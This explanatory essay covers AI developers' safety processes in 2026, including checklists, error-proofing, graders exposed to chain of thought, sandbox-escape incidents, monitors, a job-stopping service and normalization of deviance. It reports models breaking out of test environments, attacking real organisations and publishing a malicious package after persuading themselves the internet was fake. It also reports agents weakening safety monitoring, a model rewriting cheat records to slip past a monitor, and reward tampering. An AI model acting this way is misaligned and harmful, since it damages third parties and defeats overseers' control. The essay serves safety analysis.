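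A signature on a checklist item for reviewing flagged tasks shows that someone looked at them, but not that they judged them correctly. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anyone can see whether a prompt has a section on what is off limits, but they can't see whether that section is complete, as AISI learned in July. Wording can make an omission or a wrong setting less dangerous. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the first wording still applies, but the second is false and may lead the model to treat the real websites it finds as part of the exercise.

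The internet item is the hardest to classify because it involves both staff mistakes and the model's abilities. An engineer can try to open an outside page from the test machine, which will catch a connection that someone left open but not a route that nobody knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test environment, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that in September an OpenAI research model got limited internet access through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Whether a model can get out when staff have closed every connection they know about depends on its abilities, so the answer may change with the next version.

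A monitor is a similar mixture. Staff can feed it a record of known cheating and see whether it raises the alarm, much as people press the test button on a smoke detector. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test in which the monitor flagged about 90% of the sample cheats often enough to count as a severe problem. This is good evidence that the monitor works on cheats like those. One of the cheats it missed was a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

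### When graders saw the reasoning

Anthropic tries to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, because a model that loses reward for what it writes may just stop writing it, as OpenAI's coding experiment showed. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the code that sets rewards. The error affected about 8% of episodes (attempts at a task) in Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives scores for its attempts. The tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

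Anthropic had made similar mistakes before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) lists a separate error that exposed the model's reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear to its staff whether to prevent this.

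Anthropic traced the 8% error to several wrong settings in the software that runs its training tasks, where messy code had built up. Its account leaves out what first revealed the problem.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, suggests a very simple check in which someone reads exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would have to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there, and staff could run the check only once they had a representative sample of tasks. The check would almost certainly have missed the smaller Opus 4.6 error. If one episode in 10,000 is faulty, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including a faulty one, and by the rule of three, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 episodes.

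Nobody would want to read that many, but a program can. Redwood also suggests changing the reasoning in an episode, leaving everything else alone and running the grader again. If the score moves by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader must have seen the reasoning. This is a form of metamorphic testing. An interlock in the software that passes the grader only the parts of an episode on an approved list would be better still. If the reasoning isn't on the list, a task's author can't expose it by accident.

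Redwood estimates that it should have taken a few hours of work to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to build a fairly reliable process to prevent it. These are an outsider's guesses, and every known error looks easy to prevent in hindsight. But Anthropic already knew that this kind of error could happen.

OpenAI made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had seen the reasoning of some recent OpenAI models during training. OpenAI discovered this by running a new automatic detector over past training runs. Since two rival companies made the same mistake, individual carelessness is an unlikely explanation, and an error-proofing device will probably help more than reminding people to be careful.

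Anthropic's response in April was close to a forcing function. It froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the software around an agreed specification, and required every repaired task to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, including broken tasks and ones on which a model could earn reward by cheating.

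Such faults can also damage the model itself. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. No released model that Anthropic tested in its simulated cyberattack scenarios misbehaved as badly. The experiment used a high concentration of bad tasks, so a few of them in an ordinary training run may have a much smaller effect. Still, the result suggests that error-proofing the work of people who write training tasks can prevent some alignment failures, even though no device checks the model's aims.

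### A connection nobody knew was open

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. It found six runs in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were looking for a hidden flag in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company. The prompt told them everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

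In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. It couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 read a fictional firm's instructions to install a software package that didn't exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on the real public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

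Software that tests for an internet connection before each run, and blocks the run if it finds one, would probably have prevented all three incidents. The wire in General Motors' welding machine worked on the same principle. The test has to cover every machine the model can use, and Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths could have helped. The clash of names had an even simpler remedy. Internet standards reserve address endings such as ".test" that nobody can register, and a script could reject any fictional company whose address doesn't use one.

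Anthropic instead did the kind of end-of-line inspection that Shingo advised against. The earliest incident dated from April, so the fault went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

A closed connection would have prevented the harm without changing the models. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. On 30 July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, it described them and AISI's incident as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated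 reasoning and recklessness. The later description fits better because an engineer's mistake explains why the models could reach real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real.

### Safeguards now in use

Since July, both companies have added safeguards that work much like factory devices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. The models run in sandboxes with few privileges, the sandboxes run on virtual machines isolated from the underlying computer, and the whole cluster is cut off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It wants several layers because the Hugging Face incident showed that a sandbox can fail.

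Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow similar rules. They should keep the sandbox offline by default and verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution. This check could have caught the badly configured prompt in AISI's July runs.

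OpenAI's system for stopping a model, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), resembles an interlock even more closely. Researchers must link any job that runs an AI agent to an approved safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough. A central service called Control Room gives the job an identity number. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitor sends the job's number to Control Room, and within 35 seconds the model stops producing output for that job. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so jobs stop instead of running unguarded.

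The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders a halt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, as of August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent could do a great deal in an hour, but the rule rightly makes pausing the default, so a team that is too busy to investigate has to stop. Anthropic's newer filter for its cybersecurity tests acts sooner. When it detects an escape attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

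Reviews before release are less mechanical. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that under OpenAI's September training guidelines, each of several senior reviewers has a veto, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider use of agents inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

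Reviewers can still be wrong even when a rule requires the review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### Guards within the model's reach

An AI agent that works on a company's computers may be able to change the settings, logs or programs that guard it, whereas a car part can't remove the steel pin that keeps it from going in backwards. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Even if an engineer correctly ticks "monitoring on" in the morning, an agent could weaken the monitoring by the afternoon.

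Developers can put the device where the model has no access. OpenAI built Control Room into the software that runs its models because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, and a routine edit there could remove a safeguard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them. Such records would have been useful in AISI's incident, where an agent edited its earlier public activity.

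Some safeguards can fail even if the model never tampers with them. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of cheating that the company's monitor had reliably caught. When the model had one attempt at each record, none fell below the monitor's threshold for a severe problem. When it had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% did. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistic because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. A company that did train a model against its monitor, by design or by mistake, would give the model something like those repeated attempts.

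The case for error-proofing also assumes that the staff are people. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Redwood Research warns that current models mainly try to do well on what someone might check, and seem likely to miss errors like the exposed reasoning. Connection tests and checksums work whether a person or a model set up the machine. But when a model fills in a form about its own work or another model's, how far the form can be trusted depends partly on the model.

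### When every box has a tick

A company can also complete every item honestly and still drift towards disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, using a concept that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the Challenger disaster. Normalization of deviance occurs when people repeatedly break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to regard the practice as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest.

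For years, space shuttle engineers had openly recorded erosion of the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem tolerable, and the launch schedule kept slipping. The night before the January 1986 launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because of the freezing forecast. NASA should have had to show that the launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and managers overruled them.

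The Boeing 737 MAX shows how the same thing can happen within a certification process. Under pressure from a new Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down to compensate. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled some of their own engineers' concerns. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data led MCAS to push their noses down.

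Barkett and colleagues find four common causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, warnings that don't reach decision-makers, and overseers who lose their independence. They see all four in AI companies, which largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests. On this view, completing a checklist can make things worse, because a team under deadline can use it to justify going ahead. AISI accepted open internet access because it had done so with weaker models, which fits the pattern well.

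The argument has large gaps, which Barkett and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases illustrate how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies could be signs of drift or of organisations learning. Engineers can measure erosion on a seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies talk about these dangers much more than NASA or Boeing did, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

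Events in 2026 don't settle whether AI companies are drifting or learning. Reviewers' dismissal of correct warnings looks like an early stage of drift. But Anthropic's month-long freeze and OpenAI's 11-day halt after the September escape were expensive in a competitive industry, and a company that had come to see such faults as normal would probably not have stopped work over them. Barkett and colleagues propose tracking when companies change their safety policies. A company that is learning would change them when new safety evidence appears, while one that is drifting would loosen them when a competitor gets ahead.

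Safety cases carry a related risk. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. A team in a hurry can now have a model write one that reads well but nobody in the company fully understands. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing whether the person who signs can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it and say what would change their mind, but they haven't yet tried these tests on real decision-makers.

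Outside scrutiny would help with both problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire study its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, far more than outside testers usually get. Barkett and colleagues recommend going further, with assessors who don't depend on the developer's cooperation for access and aren't funded by the developer.

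Checklists are still worth keeping, and Barkett and colleagues don't suggest giving them up. They argue that new rules alone are unlikely to be enough, but several of their own proposals, such as answering every safety objection in writing, would fit on a list. Without a list, people have to rely on memory, which failed at Anthropic and Irregular for three months without anyone noticing. Process checks also protect the evidence about the model, such as its chain of thought.

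Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures are a reason not to rely on ticked boxes, so a machine should do the checking wherever it can. A team in a hurry can tick "offline" without looking, but it can't easily start a run that the software blocks until a connection test passes. The form can then record the test's result and time. It would be better to replace the honesty box with a certificate that states its assumptions and how often the model seemed to recognise the tests.
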